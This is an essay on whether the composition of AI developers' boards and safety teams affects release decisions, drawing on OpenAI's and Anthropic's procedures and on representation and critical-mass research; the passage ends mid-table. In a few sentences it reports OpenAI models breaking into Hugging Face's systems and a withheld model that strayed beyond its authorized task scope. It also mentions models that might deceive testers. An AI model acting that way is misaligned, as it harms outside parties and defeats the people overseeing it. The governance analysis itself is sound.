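# Whether the composition of AI developers' boards and safety teams affects their decisions

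## Who decides on a release, and why the members might matter

A small number of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable AI systems. Each largely decides for itself when to release a new system and what protections to include. The researchers who test the system, the company's executives and the directors who oversee the executives all help make these decisions. Some hold their posts because they know or worry about the dangers of AI, and others because they know finance, law or product design.

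Reformers often want to change who serves on AI developers' boards and safety teams. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) proposed that corporate law require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. Proposals like this depend on the assumption that who serves on such a body affects what the company does. That may be right, but the assumption combines several claims, any of which could be false.

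### Boards, executives and safety teams

A company's board of directors hires and fires senior managers, approves budgets and pay, and advises on long-term strategy, but it doesn't run the company from day to day. In a typical startup, as Fan and Nguyen explain, venture investors insist on board seats to protect a risky investment, so many directors represent investors. OpenAI and Anthropic chose other arrangements and gave safety as a reason. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects directors to the board.

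Dismissing the chief executive is the most drastic step a board can take. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within days Altman returned under a new three-member board that included only one of the previous directors.

Boards often hand a subject to a committee of a few members, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named four members: Zico Kolter, the chair, who directed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

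Executives set launch dates and allocate staff and computing power. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, they also make the final decision on ordinary releases.

Safety team members are employees who work under those executives. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (February 2025) distinguishes a preparedness team, which forecasts and measures dangerous capabilities, from the researchers who try to make models follow human intent and the platform teams who watch for abuse by customers. These people mostly supply evidence and build protections, but they can sometimes stop an activity themselves. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can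 establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### From test results to release at OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI wants to sell a new model. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff first run automated tests for three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. They test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. Outsiders may test it too. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's public record of the tests on its flagship model of September 2026, has sections on evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI.

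Staff send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. "High" means that the model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. "Critical" means that the model opens a new route to such harm, with no ready precedent. If the tests are inconclusive, the SAG can ask for deeper study, such as running a laboratory trial or having human experts attack the model.

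A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development as well. Staff describe the planned safeguards in a second document, the Safeguards Report, with evidence that they work and an estimate of the remaining risk. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones or a narrower release.

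The SAG can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they designate, decides whether to go ahead and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the SAG, which under the framework has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the SAG's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, so the person who receives the advice also chooses the advisers.

The SSC comes last in the process and can review decisions and demand reports. The full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a launch. It also wrote that the committee would have regular contact with the safety and security teams, and that company leadership would brief it on safety evaluations for major releases. Much of what these directors know about a model therefore reaches them through the executives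 whose decision they are checking.

This account is based on a text from April 2025, and parts of it are probably out of date. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that a rewrite was under way. But the main bodies have stayed in place. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, refers readers to the same decision procedure. It also says that the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees these risks for European purposes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, still describes the SAG as reviewer and the SSC as overseer.

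Some of the choices that shape a release now come months before anyone discusses a launch date. OpenAI now wants a safety review each time a model moves from one stage to the next. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

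### At Anthropic and the other developers

Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's publicly deployed models, along with any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. A new model gets a system card rather than a new Risk Report. If the model is significantly more capable than anything Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company also publishes a separate analysis of its risks.

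Internal experts draft the Risk Report, and colleagues look for gaps and weak methods. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee whose duties include carrying out the policy and approving relevant release decisions. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for development and release. The board and the LTBT receive the report, the decision and the internal criticism only afterwards.

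In one important exception, the board and the LTBT must both approve the report if marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is Anthropic's term for the argument that a model is acceptable because rivals' systems already pose similar dangers, so its own adds little. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside account from an AI governance research centre, treats the approval requirement as a safeguard for special cases, which seems the right reading. Since April 2026 the trustees have also been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and they must approve the choice of reviewers, according to the policy's version history from Anthropic (2026).

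Anthropic's policy does not call for directors or trustees to vote on an ordinary release. If composition affects these releases, it does so mainly through the two people who decide and the experts who write for them, or through the board's say over who runs the company. OpenAI gives its directors a more explicit role in individual releases, but an executive also makes the first decision there.

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose board oversees many other businesses. Founders control Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and xAI (Elon Musk), which leaves the other directors with less bargaining power.

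### What counts as a changed decision

*Composition* here means who sits on a body and in what proportions, grouped by background, beliefs, role and who appointed them. Two advisory groups with the same expertise may behave quite differently if the chief executive picked one and outside trustees picked the other.

A *safety-focused member* is a director or employee whose expertise, stated convictions or assigned duty is preventing harm from the developer's AI systems. Members often have only some of these. Seligman's seat on the SSC gave her a duty to oversee safety, but her career had been in corporate law. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in early 2026 as Head of Preparedness, had all three. He had worked on AI safety before, and his new job was devoted to it. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quoted his public warning about "extreme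 and even irrecoverable harm". Evidence about people like Scandinaro may not apply to people like Seligman.

A *release decision* is the choice to release, delay, restrict, modify or withhold an AI system. It changes if the company does something different with the system from what it would otherwise have done:

- **Cancellation.** In September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not keep well enough to the scope of its tasks, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported.
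- **Delay.** The system comes out later than planned. Outsiders can rarely confirm this, since companies seldom publish the original date.
- **Restricted access.** GPT-6 Astra went first to some cybersecurity customers, and users on the free tier did not get it, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.
- **Added safeguards.** In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company judged that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and needed stronger protections.
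- **Altered training.** In summer 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, as Help Net Security reported.

These cases illustrate kinds of change. Nothing in them yet shows that anyone's presence on a board or a team brought the change about.

Meetings, reports, new committees and senior hires do not count as changed decisions. They can come before one, but a company can also have many of them and still release the same model on the same day. A revised safety policy is a harder case, and it is best to count it only once it changes a later release.

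Safety-focused members can affect a decision without leaving a trace, because an executive who expects the SSC to object may fix the problem before the committee hears of it. Their influence also need not make decisions more cautious, since someone who understands the tests well may recognise a false alarm and speed up a release.

### The argument in five premises

Release decisions don't follow mechanically from test scores, so it may matter who makes them. OpenAI describes the finding that a model has crossed a threshold as a holistic judgement on all the evidence, and it requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves someone to decide what is sufficient. Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that ruling out one of its thresholds for Claude Opus 4.6, then a new model, took assessments "more subjective than we would like". The withheld GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier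 models at persisting with difficult tasks but fell short on staying within its authorization. Somebody had to weigh the improvement against the shortcoming, and another person might have given them different weights.

That is the opening for composition. To get from there to the claim that composition changes release decisions takes five premises:

1. Safety-focused members judge releases differently from other members, and act on that judgement.
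2. They are numerous enough, or well enough placed, to move the others.
3. The body they sit on can bind the company.
4. Evidence of danger reaches that body in time.
5. The change in decisions comes from the composition, and not from whatever produced the composition.

Who sits on a board or safety team affects a release decision only if several conditions all hold. Replacing a director with a long record in AI safety would change nothing if that director reads the same Safeguards Report as everyone else and reaches the same verdict, or has private doubts but votes yes. A director who does object may be alone against colleagues who have heard the objection before. Filling a committee with objectors is not enough if it can only advise. OpenAI could fill its Safety Advisory Group with the most cautious people in the field, and leadership could still overrule them. A body with a veto cannot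 use it on a danger that nobody has reported, or that it learns of only after the launch.

The premise about causes differs from the other four, which describe how members would influence a decision and could all be true of a company that would have made the same decision without those members. For example, a chief executive who is seriously worried about cyberattacks might appoint several security experts to the board and then postpone a model. The experts might argue and vote for the delay, but if the chief executive would have postponed the model anyway, the same worry explains both the appointments and the delay. This is a *selection effect*. Outside events can also make members seem more influential than they were. OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 followed a breach in which its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Free Press Journal reported that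 OpenAI maintained the breach was not the only reason for its new measures, but an incident on that scale might have led any set of directors to act.

One well-documented case in which all five premises held would show that composition *can* change a release. The claim that it *usually* does requires all five to hold in most cases. If each held four times in five, independently of the rest, all five would hold in about a third of cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). However, they are unlikely to be independent. A company that cares enough to appoint safety-focused directors will probably also give them powers and keep them informed, so the first four premises should hold together more often than they would if they were independent. But at those companies it is also hardest to distinguish the members' influence from the priorities of whoever appointed them.

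## Having safety-minded members and having safety acted on

The first premise depends on the assumption that who board members are affects what they do, for example that a board with an AI safety researcher on it will take safety more seriously.

Political scientists have argued for decades about the same step from membership to action, mostly over whether women in politics do more for women than men do. They have useful terms for the problem and a randomised experiment, which nobody has for AI companies.

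### Four meanings of representation

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several senses in which someone can be a representative. Formal representation depends on the rules by which a person gains and loses the right to act for others. A member of parliament has it by winning an election, however little she does afterwards. Symbolic representation depends on what people feel or accept, as when a monarch stands for a country. In descriptive representation, the representative resembles the people she stands for. A parliament with the same share of farmers as the country represents farmers descriptively.

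Pitkin used "substantive representation" to mean acting in the interest of the people represented and responding to what they want. John Stuart Mill came close to this in 1867 when he asked the House of Commons to give women the vote, although he was a man and no woman had been able to vote for him.

All four kinds of representation can occur on a company's board. A director has formal authority whether or not she reads the safety reports. A company might give a seat to a famous critic of AI mainly to reassure the public, which would be symbolic representation. A director who used to work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, provides descriptive representation because she resembles the people who worry most about AI. Only a director who tries to get a dangerous model delayed or better protected substantively represents people's interest in safety.

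Pitkin complained that descriptive representation draws attention to who legislators are and away from what they do. The same complaint applies to judging an AI developer by the number of safety experts on its board.

### Why presence might still matter

Anne Phillips, another political theorist, gave the best-known reply in *The Politics of Presence* (1995). She argued that it matters who carries out a political programme because no programme covers everything. Representatives spend much of their time on questions that nobody raised at the election, and on those they have to use their own judgement, which their experience shapes. Phillips added that people bargain harder for concerns they share, and that some groups had no say when the parties decided which ideas to offer. She thought the effect of electing more women was uncertain, but that it was more likely to advance women's concerns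 than leaving decisions to men.

Her point about discretion fits AI developers well, because they have to apply their safety rules to models that did not exist when they wrote the rules.

Jane Mansbridge tried to work out when presence helps. Her 1999 article *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* answered its own title with a "contingent 'yes'". Two of her conditions concern the quality of decisions. One is mistrust: people who have reason to distrust the powerful may speak more openly to a representative who shares their background. The other is that a group's interests are still unformed, so that no party has a position on them and no voter has asked for one. (Her remaining two conditions concern a group's standing, such as showing that its members are fit to govern.)

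Mansbridge's example of unformed interests is Carol Moseley Braun, who in 1993 was the only Black member of the US Senate. A colleague had proposed renewing a patent on the emblem of the United Daughters of the Confederacy, which included a Confederate flag. The Senate voted 52 to 48 to keep the proposal alive. Moseley Braun then told her colleagues what the flag meant to the descendants of slaves, and they voted 75 to 25 to drop it. Flag patents had not been a campaign issue, and she saw a problem that most of the other senators had not noticed.

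Both conditions plausibly have counterparts at an AI developer. A worried engineer may talk more freely to a director who has done the same work than to a former finance chief. New models also bring hazards on which nobody has a settled view, so it should help to have a director who can recognise them.

Mansbridge also listed drawbacks. Choosing from a smaller pool may mean giving up other skills, though she thought this loss small where the pool is large enough. Another drawback is essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group want the same thing and that only they can speak for it. Complacency is perhaps the most relevant here. Voters who see someone like themselves in office may stop checking what that person does, and a respected safety researcher on a board could have the same effect on journalists and regulators. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano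 (2026) seems to have seen this danger, since he asked outsiders to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

### When India reserved council headships for women

The best-known test of what presence does in practice comes from India's elected village councils, which provide wells, roads and other local services. A constitutional amendment that took effect in 1993 required a third of councils to have a woman as head. An administrative rule that worked much like a lottery determined which councils these were, and only women could stand for the post in them.

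A village that freely elects a woman may differ from its neighbours in other ways, such as having residents who already care more about clean water. When a lottery decides which villages must reserve the headship for a woman, those villages should resemble the rest on average, so a later difference in what they build probably comes from the reservation.

The economists Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo used this in *Women as Policy Makers* (2004). They collected data on 265 councils in two districts, Birbhum in West Bengal and Udaipur in Rajasthan. They inferred what men and women wanted from the requests and complaints that villagers had brought to the council. Women in both districts raised drinking water more often than men did. Roads were more of a concern for women in West Bengal and for men in Rajasthan.

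The councils' investments followed the same pattern. In West Bengal, councils with a reserved headship built or repaired about nine more drinking-water facilities than the others, which averaged about 15. In Rajasthan, they built or repaired about 2.6 more. In West Bengal, villages under reserved heads were about 18 percentage points more likely to have roads in good condition, but in Rajasthan they were about 8 points less likely.

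The most convincing result is that, under women heads, roads improved in the district where women wanted them and got worse in the district where men wanted them. If women heads had simply been more energetic or less experienced, roads should have changed in the same direction in both districts. It looks like having women in office led to decisions that reflected women's priorities, and selection can't easily explain the pattern.

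But the reservation changed the head of the council, who had the most control over what it built. That is closer to replacing a chief executive than to adding one director to a committee of five.

*Tokenism or Agency?* (2008), a later study by Radu Ban and Vijayendra Rao, was less encouraging. It found that women in reserved headships in four southern states performed, on the whole, no differently from men in unreserved posts. Women did better when they had more political experience and when upper castes were less dominant in the village. So the same legal change had clear effects in some places and little effect in others, depending partly on the leader's skill and partly on who else held power.

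Together, the two studies support a modest version of the first premise. Putting different people in charge can change decisions if they want different things and are able to get them. This doesn't mean that changing the members of a particular board will change its decisions.

### Where the comparison with AI developers fails

A safety focus is easier to change than a trait such as gender because it is a conviction or a profession. A woman who heads a council can change her mind about wells, but she generally remains a woman and keeps much of the experience that comes with it. People with a safety focus can also change roles. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until August 2026, when he left to become the company's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist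 Chris Stubbs to the trust*). His opinions may not have changed, but he now worked for the company he had overseen.

Convictions are also easier to select for. A chief executive who must appoint a safety expert can look for one who already agrees with the release schedule, and will usually find one because safety experts disagree a good deal. Some think early, limited releases give society time to adapt, while others think the same releases are reckless. Mansbridge's worry about essentialism applies here too, since there may be no single "safety view" of a release.

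No constituency elects these members, either. Village women could bring complaints to the council and vote for its head, but neither AI safety researchers nor the users of ChatGPT or Claude elect a director. Anthropic says its trustees choose their own successors in consultation with the company. A director can hardly be "responsive" in Pitkin's sense to people who cannot instruct or remove her.

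It is harder to tell whether a director represents the people at risk. They include the general public, who disagree about how much danger is acceptable, and people not yet born. Chattopadhyay and Duflo could compare what women asked for with what the councils built, but nobody can list what future people would ask for. Because future people can't speak for themselves, there is a stronger case for having a board member who considers their interests, but it is also nearly impossible to check whether that member represents them well. The best available substitute is to compare what a director does with the evidence of danger the director had at the time.

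That comparison requires records of who argued for what, and AI developers seldom publish them. Outsiders therefore tend to rely on the members' biographies, which they can see.

### Counting safety-focused directors

Biographies give different answers depending on what one looks for. The table applies four tests to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and Anthropic's board:

- **Research:** has the person done research on making AI systems safe?
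- **Other expertise:** has the person worked professionally on safety or security in some other way?
- **Concern:** has the person publicly expressed concern that AI could cause a catastrophe?
- **Appointment:** did a body without a financial stake in the company choose the person?

| Member | Research | Other expertise | Concern | Appointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's SSC** | | | | |
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Yes | No | Unclear | Disputable |
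| Paul Christiano | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputable |
| Adam D'Angelo | No | No | Unclear | Disputable |
| Paul Nakasone | No | Yes | Unclear | Disputable |
| Nicole Seligman | No | No | Unclear | Disputable |
| *Total* | *2 of 5* | *2 of 5* | *At least 1 of 5* | *0 or 5 of 5* |
| **Anthropic's board** | | | | |
| Dario Amodei | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Daniela Amodei | No | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Yasmin Razavi | No | No | Unclear | No |
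| Reed Hastings | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Chris Liddell | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Vas Narasimhan | No | Disputable | Unclear | Yes |
| *Total* | *1 of 6* | *1 or 2 of 6* | *At least 1 of 6* | *3 of 6* |

The membership lists may be out of date. When the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano was joining the SSC, it named Kolter as chair but not the other members, so the remaining three come from OpenAI's 2024 list. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the blogger loops (2026) counted six Anthropic directors and one vacant seat in early October. Jay Kreps, who runs a data company, had left the board in May, according to Kingston, a professor of business ethics.

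Research is the easiest test of whether someone is safety-minded. Kolter studies how machine-learning systems fail under deliberate attack. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. According to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, helped develop methods that use human feedback to train AI systems.

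Other expertise comes from a wider range of careers. Nakasone ran the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. Christiano qualifies again because he evaluated AI models for the US government, including for abilities relevant to national security. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, was OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy and before that a risk manager at the payments company Stripe.

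Christiano and Dario Amodei clearly meet the criterion of concern about catastrophic risk. Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, though he said these figures only express how big he thinks the problem is. Amodei is one of the prominent people who warn that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Business Today's *Anthropic eyes historic listing*. Hastings is a borderline case because the Los Angeles Times' *Netflix chairman Reed Hastings joins board of AI giant Anthropic* (2025) quoted him on AI's "economic, social, and safety challenges", which could mean anything from lost jobs to extinction. "Unclear" is the fair entry for him and the others, since a director can be very worried without publishing a number. Christiano wrote that the other members of the SSC were taking these issues seriously,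 but this is a secondhand account of their views from someone who was about to start working with them.

The two companies differ most in how members are appointed. Anthropic's trustees hold no equity and are paid only for their time and service, so the three directors they elected pass the test. The SSC is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that has no owners who could profit, and on that reading all five SSC members pass. But the foundation also holds a large equity stake in OpenAI's business, and its grants depend on what that stake is worth, so all five fail if the test is read literally.

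The "safety-focused" share of Anthropic's board ranges from one in six, when the test is research, to one in two, when the test is appointment. Five of the six members, all but Razavi, an investor, pass at least one test. On the SSC, the share ranges from none to all, depending on the test. A company and its critics could therefore each quote a true figure and give readers opposite impressions.

The tests also pick out different people. Ordinary shareholders elected both of the Anthropic directors with a background in AI safety. The three directors the Trust elected have no record of AI safety research, and only Narasimhan has a claim to other safety expertise. Replacing one of the Amodeis with another director like those the Trust has chosen would therefore make the board more independent but less expert in AI safety.

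The trustees may be part of the explanation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes them as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. As of late October, the Trust's four members were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", which seems right given the members' careers.

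A member's career only partly indicates how concerned they are about AI safety. Kingston thought the Trust had too few people who understand loss of control, but also noted that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. An economist with no background in AI research may be more worried about AI than many people with that background.

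Comparing a committee with a whole board also favors OpenAI a little, because companies put specialists on specialist committees. Anthropic's board has its own safety and risk committee, but its members are Narasimhan and Liddell, as The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported in October. Liddell is a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors and a former White House deputy chief of staff, according to Anthropic. If being assigned safety duties makes a member safety-focused, these two are the board's safety-focused directors. If research is the test instead, neither of them counts, compared with two of the SSC's five members.

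### Three hard cases

Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, is hard to classify because his experience can support either answer. He has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. A drug company has to test a product, weigh its side effects against its benefits and sometimes abandon it after expensive development. This is about as close to an AI release decision as any other industry gets. In Anthropic's announcement, the Trust's chair gave this sort of experience as a reason for choosing him. But Narasimhan has done this work as the head of a company that profits from approval, with a regulator making the final decision, whereas Anthropic has to make much of that judgement itself. The announcement also stressed his belief in AI's promise for healthcare, so the company may also have valued him as a guide to a new market.

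He also has a financial stake in the company, although the body that chose him has none. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported that a firm he and his wife own bought about $10 million of Anthropic shares, and that he holds roughly 176,000 shares in all. At the offering price of $83, they were worth about $14.6 million.

How much the expertise of Nakasone, the retired general, helps depends on the danger posed by the model under review. If criminals might steal the model or use it to attack power grids, few directors anywhere know more. The main concern with GPT-6 Astra was close to this. If the model might deceive the people testing it, a career in military intelligence helps much less. It might even incline a director towards speed, since someone who has spent years watching foreign rivals may see delay as a risk too. The column heading "Safety or security expertise" therefore combines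 two kinds of knowledge that can lead to different decisions.

Dario Amodei is both a safety researcher and Anthropic's chief executive. Judged by his research and his concern about the danger, he is the company's most safety-focused director. He is also one of the two people who decide on its releases, and he holds around 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. He counts as a safety-minded member if the board needs someone who understands the danger and takes it seriously, but not if it needs someone to check the chief executive, since he is the only director who cannot do that.

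## Whether there is a critical mass

The second premise is that safety-focused members are numerous enough, or well enough placed, to influence the others. A director who disagrees with the rest of the board about a release has one vote and can try to persuade her colleagues. Advocates of more diverse boards often put the number needed at three directors, or about 30% of the seats. Both figures come from research on women in companies and parliaments.

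The figures depend on the idea of a *critical mass*, a number or share of members above which a minority's influence in a group rises sharply. The claim is that two or three directors on a board of seven can change how the others behave, even without enough votes to overrule them, while a single director usually can't.

### Kanter's tokens

The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter studied a large company whose sales force had about 300 people, only 20 of them women. In *Some Effects of Proportions on Group Life* (1977), she attributed much of these women's experience to their small share of the group. She distinguished four kinds of group: uniform groups, which have only one kind of member; skewed groups, where the minority makes up at most about 15%; tilted groups, where it makes up roughly 15% to 40%; and balanced groups, where it makes up 40% to 50%.

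Kanter called the minority in a skewed group *tokens*, because others treat them as symbols of their category. She thought tokens face three pressures. The first is visibility. Everyone notices what a token does, so her colleagues take her mistakes as evidence about women in general. The second is exaggerated contrast, in which the majority become more conscious of what they share and leave her out of informal conversations. The third is role stereotyping. Colleagues fit the token into a familiar role, such as the mother or the pet, and she may find it easier to play along than to resist.

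These pressures also discourage tokens from allying with each other, since each can gain by showing that she isn't like the others. In a tilted group, members of the minority can form alliances, and colleagues begin to see them as individuals.

A lone safety researcher on an AI developer's board could face all three pressures. Colleagues might remember every time she warned of a harm that didn't occur, stress their own optimism when she is in the room, and treat her as "the safety person", taking her silence to mean that a model is safe. But unlike Kanter's saleswomen, who could not hide that they were women, she can keep her convictions to herself. The pressure might therefore lead her to vote yes without voicing her doubts.

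Kanter's evidence came from one company. Hewstone and colleagues (2006) tested her theory on women and men in universities and found little support for it. They compared skewed with tilted settings, and the proportions had only one effect, although women in the minority exaggerated the contrast between the sexes more than men did.

Kanter thought that small numbers cause the trouble, so any small minority would meet the same problems. The Danish political scientist Drude Dahlerup disagreed in *From a Small to a Large Minority* (1988). She pointed to male nurses, who often have successful careers despite being a small minority at work, and argued that a group's standing in society affects how its members fare inside an organisation. Zimmer (1988), in *Tokenism and Women in the Workplace*, also questioned whether raising women's share would be enough. If they are right, a famous safety researcher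 may have more influence alone on a board than Kanter's theory predicts, since her reputation doesn't depend on it.

### How 30% became a rule

Women's share of seats in the Nordic parliaments had risen to between a quarter and a third, and politicians were saying that about 30% would make the difference. Dahlerup doubted that figure, but her article helped to spread it. She interviewed 28 women politicians, surveyed the parties and looked for six kinds of change, including changes in how voters reacted to women and in the policies that parliaments adopted.

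She found several gradual changes, such as less stereotyping and less open hostility, but no turning point. Only the social climate of politics seemed to change almost automatically as the number of women grew. She couldn't separate the effect of their numbers from wider changes in society. Women had even held a majority on a few local councils, but politics hadn't changed fundamentally in any of them.

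Dahlerup suggested looking instead for "critical acts", which considerably improve a minority's position and lead to further changes. Her examples included women recruiting other women, new equality agencies, and party quotas. Norway's Labour Party adopted quotas for its internal bodies in 1981 and for its election lists in 1983, and after the 1985 election women held 42% of its seats in parliament. The size of the minority helped, because a large minority can find partners for a majority more easily than a small one, but someone still had to propose the quotas.

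The equivalent at an AI developer might be a director who persuades the board to require an outside review before every major release. She might not need two like-minded colleagues to pass the rule, and it would stay in force after she left.

Sandra Grey, in the symposium *Do Women Represent Women?* (2006), also suggested that there is no single number: 15% of seats might be enough to change what a parliament discusses, while changing policy might take 40%. The same distinction could apply to a board, where getting a danger onto the agenda is much easier than stopping a release.

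### Three studies of company boards

The number three became popular through interviews. For *Critical Mass on Corporate Boards* (2006), Kramer, Konrad and Erkut interviewed 50 women directors, 12 chief executives and seven corporate secretaries from large American companies. They presented the findings again in a better-known 2008 article. According to the interviewees, a lone woman often found that colleagues didn't listen to her, or took her opinion for the "woman's point of view". With two women, each could make sure the board dealt with a point the other had raised. With three, colleagues paid less attention to gender, partly because the women openly disagreed with one another.

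This is good evidence of how boards felt to the people on them, but weak evidence about decisions, because the researchers didn't compare what the boards decided. A separate interview study, *Does Critical Mass Matter?*, found more limited support for the theory in 46 interviews with directors and other insiders.

*Critical Mass Theory and Women Directors' Contribution to Board Strategic Tasks* (Torchia, Calabrò and colleagues, 2010) used a larger sample of 317 Norwegian firms, surveyed in 2005 and 2006. Each firm had 6 to 12 directors, fewer than half of them women. Chief executives rated how much their boards took part in proposing, deciding, carrying out and following up long-term strategy. Boards with at least three women, 19% of the sample, were rated as more involved than the others, after the researchers controlled for board size, industry and other differences.

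That result can't show that three is a turning point. The study compared boards with at least three women to all other boards, so it would have found a positive effect even if each additional woman had made the same difference. A 2011 follow-up with the same number of firms tested this better by separating boards with one, two and at least three women. It linked having three or more women to greater innovation. But the firms reported their own innovation, and neither study can rule out that more active companies appoint more women.

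The reason for testing three directors is also weak. Torchia and colleagues took the number from Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing others give a wrong answer. The pressure to conform rose markedly once three others gave that answer. But those three were a unanimous majority facing one person, whereas three directors on a board of nine face six. Asch's results are arguably more relevant to the value of a second dissenter, since a single ally who gave the right answer removed most of the pressure.

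*Gender Diversity in the Boardroom and Firm Performance* (Joecks, Pull and Vetter, 2012) is a common source for the 30% figure on company boards. It covers 151 listed German companies from 2000 to 2005 and measures return on equity, which is profit as a percentage of the owners' capital. The average return was 9.6% at companies with an all-male supervisory board, 7.7% where women held some seats but fewer than 20%, and 12.3% where they held 20% to 40%.

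To locate the critical mass, Joecks and colleagues fitted a curve. They used an index of diversity, *H*, which runs from 0 for an all-male board to 1 for a board with equal numbers of men and women. Compared with an all-male board, the predicted change in return, in percentage points, was

−18.2*H* + 21.1*H*²

The change is negative at first and returns to zero when *H* = 18.2/21.1 ≈ 0.86, or about 31% women. The boards averaged just over 11 members, so this is about three women.

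The 30% figure is therefore a break-even point on a smooth curve, and nothing changes suddenly there. Joecks and colleagues called it "rather tentative", because the U-shaped pattern did not hold when they used other performance measures or control variables. Their finding that boards with three or more women did better than boards with one was more robust.

Profit is also a poor measure of influence over safety. A director who persuaded the board to delay a lucrative model might look like a failure by that measure. None of the three studies measured whether a minority had stopped something the majority wanted to do.

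### How one more member could tip a board

The evidence for a particular number is weak, but a threshold could plausibly exist. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes a crowd in which each person joins a riot only after a certain number of others have. Suppose 100 people are in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, only one person riots. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would probably blame a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second.

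The same reasoning works for a board. Suppose that each of seven directors will back delaying a model once a certain number of others do, and that their thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The director with threshold 0 backs the delay. Everyone else needs to see at least two supporters and sees only one, so no one else joins.

If one of the directors with threshold 2 retires and a second person with threshold 0 takes the seat, two directors back the delay from the start. That is enough for the remaining director with threshold 2 to join them. Three supporters are then enough for the director with threshold 3, and so on until all seven support the delay, compared with only one before the appointment.

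In general, support reaches everyone in a group of *N* people only if, for every whole number *L* from 0 to *N* − 1, more than *L* members have a threshold of *L* or less (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020, *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*). The original board fails this condition at *L* = 1, because only one director has a threshold of 1 or less and at least two are needed.

The critical number for a board of seven depends on the other directors, and it is not always two. The table shows what happens with different colleagues. "Committed" directors are those with threshold 0.

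| Thresholds | Committed directors | Average threshold | Final supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
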